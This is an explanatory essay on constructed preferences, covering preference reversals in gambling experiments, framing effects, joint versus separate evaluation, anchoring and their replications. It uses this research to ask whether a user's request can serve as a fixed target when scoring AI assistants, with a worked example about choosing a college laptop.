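# Constructed preferences and whether a user's request is a fixed target for scoring AI assistants

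## What does it mean to say that a preference is constructed?

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. A person can prefer tea to coffee even when nobody is offering either. Researchers study preferences through elicitation, which is any procedure for getting a person to state or show one, such as a choice, a rating, a price or a clarifying question. For more than half a century, psychologists have found that people often work out what they prefer while they are answering, so their answers depend partly on how the question was asked. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked or when choosing, rather than recalls from memory.

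The finding matters for AI assistants because developers evaluate them by scoring their replies to requests. A request states what a person wants, and the scoring usually treats the want behind it as the correct answer. If the person is still forming that want while typing the request or reading the reply, the scorer has less to compare the reply with than it seems.

### The standard picture

Economists traditionally model a person as having one ranking that covers every option. In his 1995 review article *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic defines the two properties that utility theory requires of this ranking. It is complete if, for any options x and y, the person prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If the ranking has both properties and the list of options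 is finite, we can assign each option a number so that a preferred option always has a higher number. That number is the option's utility, and a rational chooser picks the option with the highest utility.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it may seem, because being indifferent between two options means judging them equally good, which is different from having no judgment about how they compare. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish the two cases. If a job-seeker is truly indifferent between two jobs, an extra $50 a year on one of them should make her prefer it. If she still cannot say which she prefers, she probably had not ranked them at all.

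Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, list three further assumptions of the formal models: the link between an option's features and its value is stable over time and across measurement procedures, it has no jumps, and it is infinitely precise, so that an exact rate of exchange exists between any two features. The models treat people "as if" they ranked options this way and don't describe the mental process, so an economist can use them without believing that anyone has a ranking stored in their head. The idea that people have a stored ranking that they simply report when asked is the psychological version, and it is how most people would define a preference.

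For the picture to hold, preferences must satisfy invariance: they must stay the same across equivalent descriptions, ways of answering and sets of options. Slovic names the requirements for descriptions and for ways of answering. The requirement for sets of options follows from the assumption, as Bettman, Luce and Payne (2006), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, put it, that each option has a utility that depends only on the option. An example of each:

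- **Descriptions.** A patient who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate should also accept it when the surgeon speaks of 10% mortality.
- **Ways of answering.** Someone who chooses a concert ticket over a book voucher should also put the higher price on the ticket.
- **Sets of options.** A diner who prefers soup to salad should still prefer soup to salad after the waiter mentions that there is also a pie.

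Slovic notes that we can find the heavier of two objects by putting both on a pan balance or by weighing each on a sliding scale, and that both methods give the same order. This agreement is part of the reason for thinking that weight is a property of the object, independent of how we weigh it. The experiments described in the next two sections found that different ways of eliciting preferences often give different orders.

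### The constructive view

Psychologists adopted the standard picture from economics in the 1950s, and it soon drew objections. In 1956 Herbert Simon argued that people have limited powers of attention and calculation, so they look for an option that is good enough rather than maximising anything. In 1968 Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein found that people judging simple gambles focused mostly on the odds when they chose or rated, and mostly on the dollar amounts when they set prices. By 1971 they had used this to produce preference reversals, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result but reproduced it.

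Researchers' terms for preferences changed more slowly than the evidence. Weber and Johnson recount that researchers in 1971 called preferences "labile" because they shifted with how people were asked to answer, and that by the early 1990s researchers were studying cases in which a preference might not exist until a task required one. The later idea goes considerably further, because a labile preference could still be a real one that is hard to measure.

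Slovic illustrates three views of preference with a joke about baseball umpires, which he takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them." The first stands for the view that a preference exists in the way body temperature does, and people report it as best they can, perhaps with some bias. The second stands for the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire. He writes that people facing a hard choice assemble a preference on the spot rather than consulting a "master list", for instance by relying on whichever feature seems most important or by ignoring differences that look minor.

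He borrows the phrase "adaptive decision maker" from Payne, Bettman and Johnson, whose *Behavioral Decision Research* (1992) was an early review written from the constructive side. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that because people have limited processing capacity, consumers often have no well-defined preference to consult, so they use whatever strategy suits the task. The psychologist Eldar Shafir, in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, adds that people lack clear and reliable procedures for assigning values to options. By 2006 there was enough work for a large collection, *The Construction of Preference*, which Lichtenstein and Slovic edited and which has the same title as the 1995 article. Its thesis is that people must sometimes construct their preferences from whatever cues are available, even when the cues mislead them.

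The qualifiers "often" and "sometimes" matter in these statements. Slovic applies the view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples are gambles, jobs, homes, cars, surgical treatments and environmental policies. A person who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years presumably does not construct a preference for it when ordering. Weber and Johnson hold a middle position even about the harder cases. They argue that people answer by retrieving past reactions and associations, so a preference is neither built from first principles each time nor permanently fixed.

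The kind of construction also matters. Few people have the product of 17 and 24 in memory, yet everyone who works it out correctly gets 408, however the question is worded. If people constructed preferences like that, the standard picture would need only a small amendment, since the answer would be settled before anyone asked. The trouble comes from construction whose outcome varies with the question. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, took this to mean that measuring preferences is closer to architecture than to archaeology, and they proposed a "building code" for doing it well. On this view, whoever asks the question is partly responsible for the answer, unlike an archaeologist, who uncovers what is already there.

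### Non-attitudes, random error and changes of mind

Unstable answers do not by themselves show that a preference is constructed, because they can also come from people with no opinion. Such answers are called non-attitudes. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to be answering at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe non-attitudes as answers people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

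Ghafouri and colleagues separate the two phenomena by whether the subject gives a person considerations to weigh. Someone who rates a chatbot's routine greeting on a long scale, and gives wildly different numbers on different days, has nothing to weigh. When people judge an AI's neutral reply on a disputed political topic, they have many considerations and several legitimate ways of weighing them. Their rating of that reply is a constructed preference, and it carries partial information because it shows which considerations they found important at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. The dispute over survey answers about public policy is older and still unresolved. Freeder, Lenz and Turney report in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that researchers agree the answers are unstable but disagree about whether the instability is real or only measurement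 error.

A constructed preference differs from a fixed preference measured with random error. An imprecise thermometer gives readings that scatter around the true temperature, so the average of many readings comes close to it. With a constructed preference, the answers shift in a predictable direction when the wording changes. Repeating one wording a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how people respond to that wording, and averaging across several wordings gives a result that depends on the mix. Some cases are less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference for A, and that training an AI system on it can be defensible.

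An ordinary change of mind is also different, because it starts from an existing preference. A man who liked the idea of a motorbike, watched a friend crash one and now wants a car had a real preference before and has a real one now. He can say what changed his mind, and rewording the question will not make him want the motorbike again. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, list many sources of such change, including ageing, hunger and an approaching deadline. A scorer can handle most of them by asking which preference the person held on the day, but if the preference is constructed, that day's answer may depend on who asked and how.

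### The fixed-target assumption

Kanwal and Tran argue that much AI research implicitly treats human preferences as stable, stored inside the person and merely revealed by choice. Ghafouri and colleagues find a similar view in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its responses. In this view, each judge has a preference, the rating task captures it, and pooling the ratings recovers the truth. Applied to a single user and a single request, this view becomes the fixed-target assumption, which consists of four conditions.

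1. **Existence.** The want exists before the request.
2. **Completeness.** The want is complete enough to rank the outputs that the assistant might produce.
3. **Invariance.** Equivalent ways of asking reveal the same want.
4. **Independence.** The assistant's reply does not alter the want.

Scoring relies on each of these conditions in a different way. An output can be right or wrong about a want only if that want exists. If it doesn't, a grader who marks an answer as a miss is comparing it with a want that the grader or the question has supplied. As the arithmetic case shows, though, a want can exist before the user has thought of it in words, as long as settled facts about the user already determine it.

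Completeness lets the grader rank two outputs. It is weaker than completeness in utility theory, because the user only needs to rank the replies being scored, not every possible reply. But when the user's want doesn't determine how two replies compare, a grader who must pick a winner will fall back on something else, such as personal taste or a preference for longer answers. The resulting score looks the same as one based on what the user wanted.

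Invariance lets a grader treat the wording of a request only as evidence of what the user wants. Without it, two people with the same needs, or one person on two afternoons, could end up with different correct answers by phrasing the request differently. An assistant would then gain or lose points because of the phrasing. Benchmarks that store only one wording per task are vulnerable to this problem, and their scores won't reveal it.

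A user's preference stays a fixed target between the request and the scoring if it is independent of the assistant's reply. But a reply contains descriptions, numbers and a short list of options, which experimenters vary to change people's preferences. Even a neutral question can have an effect. Weber and Johnson cite research in which people who answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a personal computer bought about a third more of them in the following months. If the reply helps form the preference, a user who calls it a perfect match is partly reporting the assistant's influence. Doctors face the same difficulty. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that physicians help construct a patient's preference when they inform the patient and frame the options, and that they must do so consciously and without domination.

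A preference can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A user may have a firm and complete preference for dark chocolate, which satisfies the first three, but lose it after reading a persuasive paragraph about milk chocolate. Another user may have an incomplete preference that no reply would change.

### A laptop for college under $900

Suppose a student asks an assistant for "a laptop for college under $900". She has never considered how much battery life she would give up for a lighter laptop. The assistant finds two at $850 that differ only in weight and battery life. One weighs 1.1 kg and runs for eight hours, and the other weighs 1.7 kg and runs for fifteen.

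The request meets the existence condition for the parts it states. She wanted a laptop before she typed anything, she wanted it for college, and she had a spending limit. These parts would probably stay the same if the request were reworded, and no ordinary reply will persuade her that she wanted a desktop computer. So a grader can mark down a $1,300 machine or a tablet with some confidence. However, the limit may come from her bank balance or from an advertisement for an $899 model that she saw that morning, in which case a different advertisement would have produced a different limit. "Under $900" also doesn't tell the grader whether she would be happier paying $700 than $850.

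Her request, as worded, fails the completeness condition for these two machines because it doesn't rank seven extra hours of battery against 600 grams of weight. She might still have a latent answer. If she spent her school years hauling a heavy bag between buildings, those memories may determine her answer as soon as someone raises the question. The existence condition would then hold for this part of her preference too, as it does for 17 times 24. If she has no such history, there may be no answer until she makes one.

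Invariance and independence are then the conditions most likely to fail. She may pick the light laptop when asked to choose, but name a price for the longer battery life that implies the opposite preference. A reply headed "best lightweight laptops for students" could make her care most about weight, while one that opens with a story about lecture halls without sockets could make her care most about battery life. Kanwal and Tran note that choosing changes preferences mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, as hers is here. She may well be happy with whichever laptop the assistant recommends and sincerely say that it was what she had in mind.

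## Does the way a question is asked change what people want?

Invariance is easiest to test with gambles, because a gamble consists of a few numbers and anyone can work out what it pays on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In each pair, the P bet had a high probability of winning a modest sum, and the $ bet had a lower probability of winning a much larger one. This is one of their pairs:

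| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 |

A bet's expected value is its average result over many plays, and the expected values of these two bets differ by one cent. A cautious person may prefer the P bet, and someone who enjoys a long shot may prefer the $ bet. Utility theory allows either preference, but it requires the person to keep the same preference however the question is asked.

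### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates looked at pairs of bets and picked the one they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

Suppose that a student picks the P bet and later asks $4 for it, but asks $6 for the $ bet. (The prices are invented, but the pattern was common.) His answers imply the following:

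1. He chose the P bet over the $ bet, so he ranks the P bet higher.
2. His selling price is the sum that he considers exactly as good as the bet, so the $ bet ranks level with $6 and the P bet ranks level with $4.
3. He prefers $6 to $4, so by transitivity he ranks the $ bet higher.

No single ranking can contain both the first and third lines, whatever the student's attitude to risk. Lichtenstein and Slovic also described how a dealer could exploit him. The dealer sells the student the $ bet for $6, takes it back in exchange for the P bet, which the student says he would rather play, and then buys the P bet for $4. The student has lost $2 without playing either bet, and the dealer owns both again and can repeat the trades.

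When students chose the P bet, they put a higher price on the $ bet 83% of the time. When they chose the $ bet, they put a higher price on the P bet only 6% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the difference, because students rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), whether or not they later reversed.

Careless answers would produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated whether carelessness alone could produce this pattern. They assumed that a fraction *p* of people truly prefer the P bet, both when choosing and when pricing, and that people sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Under these assumptions, the observed answers determine *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25, its value when people split evenly. Their three experiments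 gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of *p* fits. An even split comes closest, but errors would then make the two kinds of reversal equally common, and one kind was far more common than the other.

The second experiment asked how much people would pay to buy each bet. Buying prices were lower, especially for the $ bets, and reversals became less frequent, even though this is the version in which utility theory permits some reversals, because paying for a bet changes how much money the person has when it pays out. With 49 pairs of bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic could also check which numbers influenced people's responses. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the $ bet had the smaller one. The size of the possible loss had no such effect on prices. The size of the possible win affected prices but had almost no correlation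 with choices (−0.03).

In the third experiment, 14 students received individual instruction and played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Lichtenstein and Slovic had them price the bets using a procedure from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The student names a selling price, and the wheel then generates a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he plays it. He does best to name the price the bet is really worth to him, because a higher price can only make him miss a sale he would have liked, and a lower one can only make him sell for less than the bet is worth to him.

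The students still reversed their preferences. Afterwards the experimenter interviewed eleven of them and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they saw how the dealer could drain their points. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. These interviews are weak evidence that the students had a settled underlying ranking. Nine agreed that something needed correcting, but they were under pressure from an experimenter who had told them their answers could be called irrational.

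### A casino and two sceptical economists

Students playing for small stakes may have little reason to think hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for ten weeks. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; journal version 1973) reported on 53 complete games by 44 players, including seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. They staked their own money, and although most chips were worth five or ten cents, the largest loss was $82.75.

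Among favourable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times and then priced the $ bet higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%. The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which were mirror images of the favourable ones, so the $ bet carried a large possible loss. These bets tested whether the reversals happened only because players overprice everything or ask high prices to keep playing. On unfavourable bets, either habit would have worked against the effect. Players still reversed in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. When they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher 76% of the time. That figure is less reliable than the 81%, because the analysis left out 182 of 530 pairs of answers, mostly cases where a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

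| Experiment | People | Stakes | Predicted reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | 173 | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices | 66 | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices with training | 14 | real | 56% | 11% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, casino, favourable bets | 44 | real | 81% | 10% |
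| Lichtenstein and Slovic, casino, unfavourable bets | 44 | real | 76% | 20% |

*Each percentage is a share of the choices after which that kind of reversal was possible.*

In 1979, Grether and Plott set out to discredit the result. They listed thirteen possible explanations for it, including weak incentives, confusion, unsophisticated subjects, and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, whom subjects might suspect of deceiving them. They then designed experiments to remove these causes. Among people who chose a P bet, 56% priced the $ bet higher when there were no real incentives, and 70% did when there were.

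### Money, repetition and markets

Later, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, re-analysed existing data, examining the pattern of errors as well as the overall rate of reversals. They found that payments which reward honest answers bring choices and prices closer together across a group. Under such payments, they argue, a model of stable preferences plus random error fits the data as well as any model could. Lichtenstein and Slovic had held that reasonable error rates could not explain their casino results, so the two teams disagree about whether noise alone can explain reversals when people are paid. This matters for scoring because asking a question repeatedly averages out noise but can't reconcile two different rankings.

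Repetition has a clearer effect. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value. In the first round the usual reversals appeared, with or without financial incentives. By the fifth round, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and predicted reversals no longer outnumbered opposite ones. People who priced bets individually, using the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, began with the same results as those in the auction but ended with different ones, so repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement and something about the market contributed.

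One explanation is that the auction helped people discover what they already wanted. Another is that people saw others' prices and moved their own bids towards them. Economists call this second process shaping, and it would make answers consistent by giving people a preference they didn't already have. The auction results alone don't show which explanation is right. Collins and James (2015) distinguish the existence of reversals, which persisted when Grether and Plott changed the method, from their frequency, which Cox and Grether reduced. A person who makes a request to an assistant once and never sees anyone else's answer is more like a bidder in the first round than in later ones.

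One of the 1971 students said his valuation of the $ bet changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* by making it easier or harder for people to recall the other bet while pricing one. The rate of reversals did not change as predicted. People can evidently remember the other bet and still price the two in an order that contradicts their choice.

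### Two descriptions of one disease

A preference reversal involves two different tasks. A framing effect is simpler to describe, because the task stays the same and only the words change. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease which would probably kill 600 people. They gave 152 students a choice between two programs:

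- Under Program A, "200 people will be saved".
- Under Program B, there is a one-third probability of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody.

A second group, of 155 students, read the same story with different programs:

- Under Program C, "400 people will die".
- Under Program D, there is a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will.

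Program C has the same outcome as Program A, since 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors, and Program D has the same outcomes as Program B. Yet 72% of the first group, who read about lives saved, chose the certain program, compared with only 22% of the second group, who read about deaths. Utility theory allows people to be either cautious or bold with other people's lives, but their preference shouldn't depend on whether the same outcomes are described as lives saved or deaths. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call this change in preference a violation of invariance, which they treat as a criterion of rational choice.

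The psychologist David Mandel questioned whether the two descriptions are equivalent. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Program A is then better than Program C, and people who prefer A to a gamble but prefer a gamble to C are responding sensibly to different information. If so, adding the word "exactly" should remove the effect. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the comparison in *Exactly*, a post on their blog Data Colada, and concluded that the framing effect does not depend on this ambiguity. People also show an effect when each option's description covers both the survivors and the dead, although the particular words still account for much of the variation in their choices.

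This kind of framing affects risky choice by changing how willing people are to gamble. In attribute framing, the experimenter describes one feature of an object positively or negatively, and people rate the object. There is no gamble and often no choice. In a 1988 experiment, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth described ground beef to some people as 75% lean and to others as 25% fat. People rated the "lean" beef higher, but the difference shrank after they had tasted it. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth argued in a 1998 review that researchers should keep the two kinds of framing apart because they probably have different causes, and that attribute framing gives more consistent results. An assistant's reply is also more likely to contain attribute framing, for example by describing a laptop's battery as lasting "all day" or as needing a charge every night.

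### What happened when many laboratories tried again

Many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate, so the framing effect needed retesting too. Klein and colleagues (2014) tested thirteen effects for the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They used the same computer-based procedure at every site, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The framing effect, tested with the disease problem, replicated. Two other effects, which involved brief exposure to a flag or to pictures of money, did not.

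The disease problem had a smaller effect in the replication than in the original, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation) of about 0.6 rather than 1.1. If answers centre on an even split, a *d* of 0.6 corresponds to roughly 63% choosing the certain program in one frame and 37% in the other. That is a gap of 26 percentage points, compared with the 50 Tversky and Kahneman found.

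Four years later a larger project, Many Labs 2, tested a different problem from the same 1981 article. Participants imagined buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, then learning that another branch, twenty minutes' drive away, sold one of them for $5 less. Of the original participants, 68% said they would make the trip to save $5 on a $15 item, but only 29% would do so to save the same $5 on a $125 item. Kahneman and Tversky attribute such results to how people organise the outcomes of a transaction, which leads them to compare the $5 with the price of the single item. *55 effect sizes from Many Labs 2 replication studies*, a public data set, lists the result from each of the 55 samples.

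| Problem | Original result | Original *d* | Replicated *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (Many Labs) | 72% against 22% | about 1.1 | about 0.6 |
| Drive to save $5 (Many Labs 2) | 68% against 29% | about 0.9 | about 0.4 |

Both effects fell by about half but remained well above zero. The smaller figures are more reliable because they come from thousands of people in many places, while the originals came from one or two universities. An atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, lists four attempts to replicate *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. All four succeeded, including a 2021 study by Otterbring and colleagues that found the disease effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. The count slightly overstates the support for the disease effect, because the list also includes tests of other ideas about framing.

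Many Labs also repeated an experiment on question wording that Donald Rugg had published in 1941. In Rugg's experiment, 62% of Americans asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so the figures should match. Klein and colleagues found an even larger difference than Rugg had. Across the thirteen effects they tested, whether people took part online or in a laboratory, in the United States or abroad, mattered much less than which effect was being tested. The samples came mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich societies, so this consistency may not extend to everyone who uses an AI assistant.

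### Judging options together or one at a time

People can also change their ranking when the descriptions and the task stay the same and only the number of options they see changes. In a 1996 article on what he called the evaluability hypothesis, Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and was like new except for a torn cover.

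People who saw both dictionaries were willing to pay more for the larger one with the torn cover than for the smaller, undamaged one, on average $27 against $19. People who saw only one of the two would pay more for the smaller one, $24 against $20. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number has little effect on them until they can compare it with another, while anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

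Neither way of asking is obviously right. Someone who wants to look up musical terms will probably be better served by 20,000 entries, which favours judging the dictionaries together. But a buyer takes home only one dictionary and lives with its torn cover, and may never again think about how many entries the other had. Graders who ask users to rate replies separately could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from graders who show two replies side by side, without either making a mistake.

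Hsee later found a related pattern with gifts, which Many Labs 2 included. People thought a giver more generous when the gift was a $45 scarf, expensive for a scarf, than when it was a $55 coat, cheap for a coat. Unlike the framing effects, this effect did not shrink in the replication, where *d* was about 0.8, compared with about 0.7 in the original. The replication covers only people who saw a single gift. That is the part of the pattern that needs explaining, because anyone who sees both prices can tell which gift cost more.

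### From groups to individuals

Tversky and Kahneman gave the two versions of the disease problem to different people, so they never observed anyone changing an answer, but their results do limit how many people would have. The certain program was chosen by 72% of those who read about lives saved and 22% of those who read about deaths. Assuming the two groups were alike, if everyone who chose it when reading about deaths would also have chosen it when reading about lives saved, 50% of people would have switched. If no one would have chosen it both times, 72% would have switched in one direction and 22% in the other. The share of people whose choice depends on the wording is therefore between 50% and 94%. The effect in Many Labs was smaller, with approximately 63% and 37% choosing the certain program, and the same calculation gives a range of 26% to 100%. That result shows that wording affects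 the group's choices on average, but not whether it affects most people's.

Preference reversals come closer to evidence about individuals, because the same person both chooses and sets prices. In the first 1971 experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. In the casino, 33 players chose a mixture of favourable P bets and $ bets, so they could have shown either kind of reversal, and 28 of them showed the predicted kind at a higher rate. But the casino players answered each question only once, and Lichtenstein and Slovic acknowledged that they did not know how reliably players would repeat their answers.

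Economists have tried to measure how consistent people are by scoring how closely each person's choices fit a single ranking. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that these scores have low reliability and replicated the finding in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. Someone who looks inconsistent in one session may look consistent in the next, so a single score is poor evidence of a lasting trait.

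The student who wants a laptop for college is in the same position. Experiments can support a forecast that more students will pick the light laptop after a reply that emphasizes weight, but they can't identify the students who would have picked it anyway. To find out whether she is one of them, a researcher would have to ask her to choose after each description, more than once, and the descriptions she had already heard could affect her later choices.

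## Do starting numbers and the options on offer change what people want?

Starting numbers and extra options may change people's answers even when the wording is neutral. Anchoring occurs when an arbitrary starting number pulls a later valuation toward it. A menu effect occurs when adding or removing a third option changes someone's preference between the other two. The first studies of both reported striking results, and researchers have argued ever since about how large the effects are and where they occur.

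### Bids that followed a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning prices. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar amount (25 became $25) and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. Then they named the most they would pay. Either answer could determine whether a sale took place, and the second went through the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

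The table gives the average bids of the students whose numbers fell in the lowest and highest fifths.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

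Each fifth contains only about eleven students, so these averages are rough. The correlations between number and bid use the whole class and range from 0.32 to 0.52. A typical correlation of 0.39, when squared, means that the social security number accounted for about 15% of the variation in bids for a product. That is a lot for a number that has nothing to do with the product, though other factors accounted for most of the variation.

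The students were much more consistent about which product was better. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues use the term "coherent arbitrariness" for this combination, in which people rank similar things sensibly but the overall level of their valuations is arbitrary.

### Why the pattern can pass for a stable preference

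Ariely and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose a student whose number ends in 25 would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If asked whether she would buy the average wine for $25, she could answer either way, because $25 is within her range. If she says yes, she has committed herself to valuing the average wine at $25 or more. Because she remembers that answer, she then values the rare wine above that amount, which keeps her answers consistent.

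Students might have relied on the number because they knew little about the products. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues ran further experiments with an unpleasant noise, which students could sample in full beforehand. In the second experiment, 132 people at MIT heard a high-pitched tone for 30 seconds. Some were then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more when the tone lasted longer, in about the same proportions.

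The order of the questions also affected the prices. In an experiment with tones ten times as long, students who began with the 100-second tone asked $3.78 for it, and students who began with the 600-second tone asked $5.16, only about a third more for a tone six times as long. Students then adjusted from their first price. Those who worked up to 600 seconds asked $7.15 for that tone, and those who worked down to 100 seconds asked $2.01.

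Ariely and colleagues tested whether the order in which people saw suggested payments affected how much they asked for. The order should not have mattered if people treated the payments as information about a fair price. One group considered payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, each for a different noise, and the other considered the same payments in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three numbers, but the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63.

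An economist who studied any one of these students would see higher prices for longer noises and better wine, and few contradictions, as you would expect from someone reporting a fixed ranking. The arbitrary part becomes visible only when we compare people who started from different numbers. An evaluator of AI assistants has the same problem when a user states a budget and then answers every follow-up question consistently with it. The user may have had that budget beforehand, or may only be remembering what they said.

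The number had less influence on what people liked. In the longer-tone experiment, students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, and the number had no detectable effect on the ranking. But it did affect trade-offs that didn't involve money. In the last experiment, people traded the noise against a drink of Gatorade mixed with vinegar. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. The starting number changed the rate at which people traded one thing for another. The student likewise has no settled rate of exchange between battery life and weight.

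### Attempts to repeat the result

Economists soon tested whether the effect was as large as it seemed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, asked students at UCLA for buying prices (willingness to pay, or WTP) or selling prices (willingness to accept, or WTA), with about 80 students in each experiment on consumer goods. The starting number came from a computer instead of a social security number, because some students in a pilot had worried about privacy. Both teams included a cordless keyboard, which allows a direct comparison:

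| Experiment | Question | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Buying price | $16 | $56 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Buying price | $31 | $28 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Selling price | $39 | $47 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, without explaining the pricing procedure | Selling price | $40 | $42 |

For five of the six goods in the buying experiment, students given the highest starting numbers bid less than students given the lowest. In the selling experiments, students with the highest numbers usually asked for slightly more, and only a financial calculator showed a gap of about three to one. That gap didn't recur when Fudenberg and colleagues tested the same calculator again. They concluded that the effect is real but small.

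Samples of this size can rule out a large effect much more easily than a small one. With 78 people, the test would almost always detect a correlation of 0.39, the typical value in the 2003 experiment, but by my calculation it would miss a correlation of 0.2 nearly half the time.

 

The two teams' procedures differed in several ways, any of which might explain the gap. For example, people may not regard a social security number as arbitrary. Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson in which a third of participants in one experiment thought the number was informative, and 57% in another thought the experimenter wanted it to influence them. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from participants cooperating with the experimenter.

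Fudenberg and colleagues also had 108 students price simple gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and found no anchoring. They suggest this is because people are more familiar with money than with keyboards. But Lichtenstein and Slovic had found their preference reversals with gambles too, so people's prices can still contradict their choices even when a random number doesn't affect those prices.

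In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List published a repeat of the noise experiment. The effect was smaller than in the original and not statistically significant. They also explained why a surprising first result deserves caution, using a formula for the probability that a positive finding is true:

probability = (1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of tested effects that are real, 1 − β is the chance that a test detects a real effect, and α is the chance that it reports an effect that doesn't exist. If one tested effect in ten is real, and tests detect 80% of real effects and report an effect in 5% of cases where there is none, the chance that a positive finding is true is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. A second, independent positive finding raises the chance to 97%. Ariely and colleagues had six experiments, but the same team designed and ran them all.

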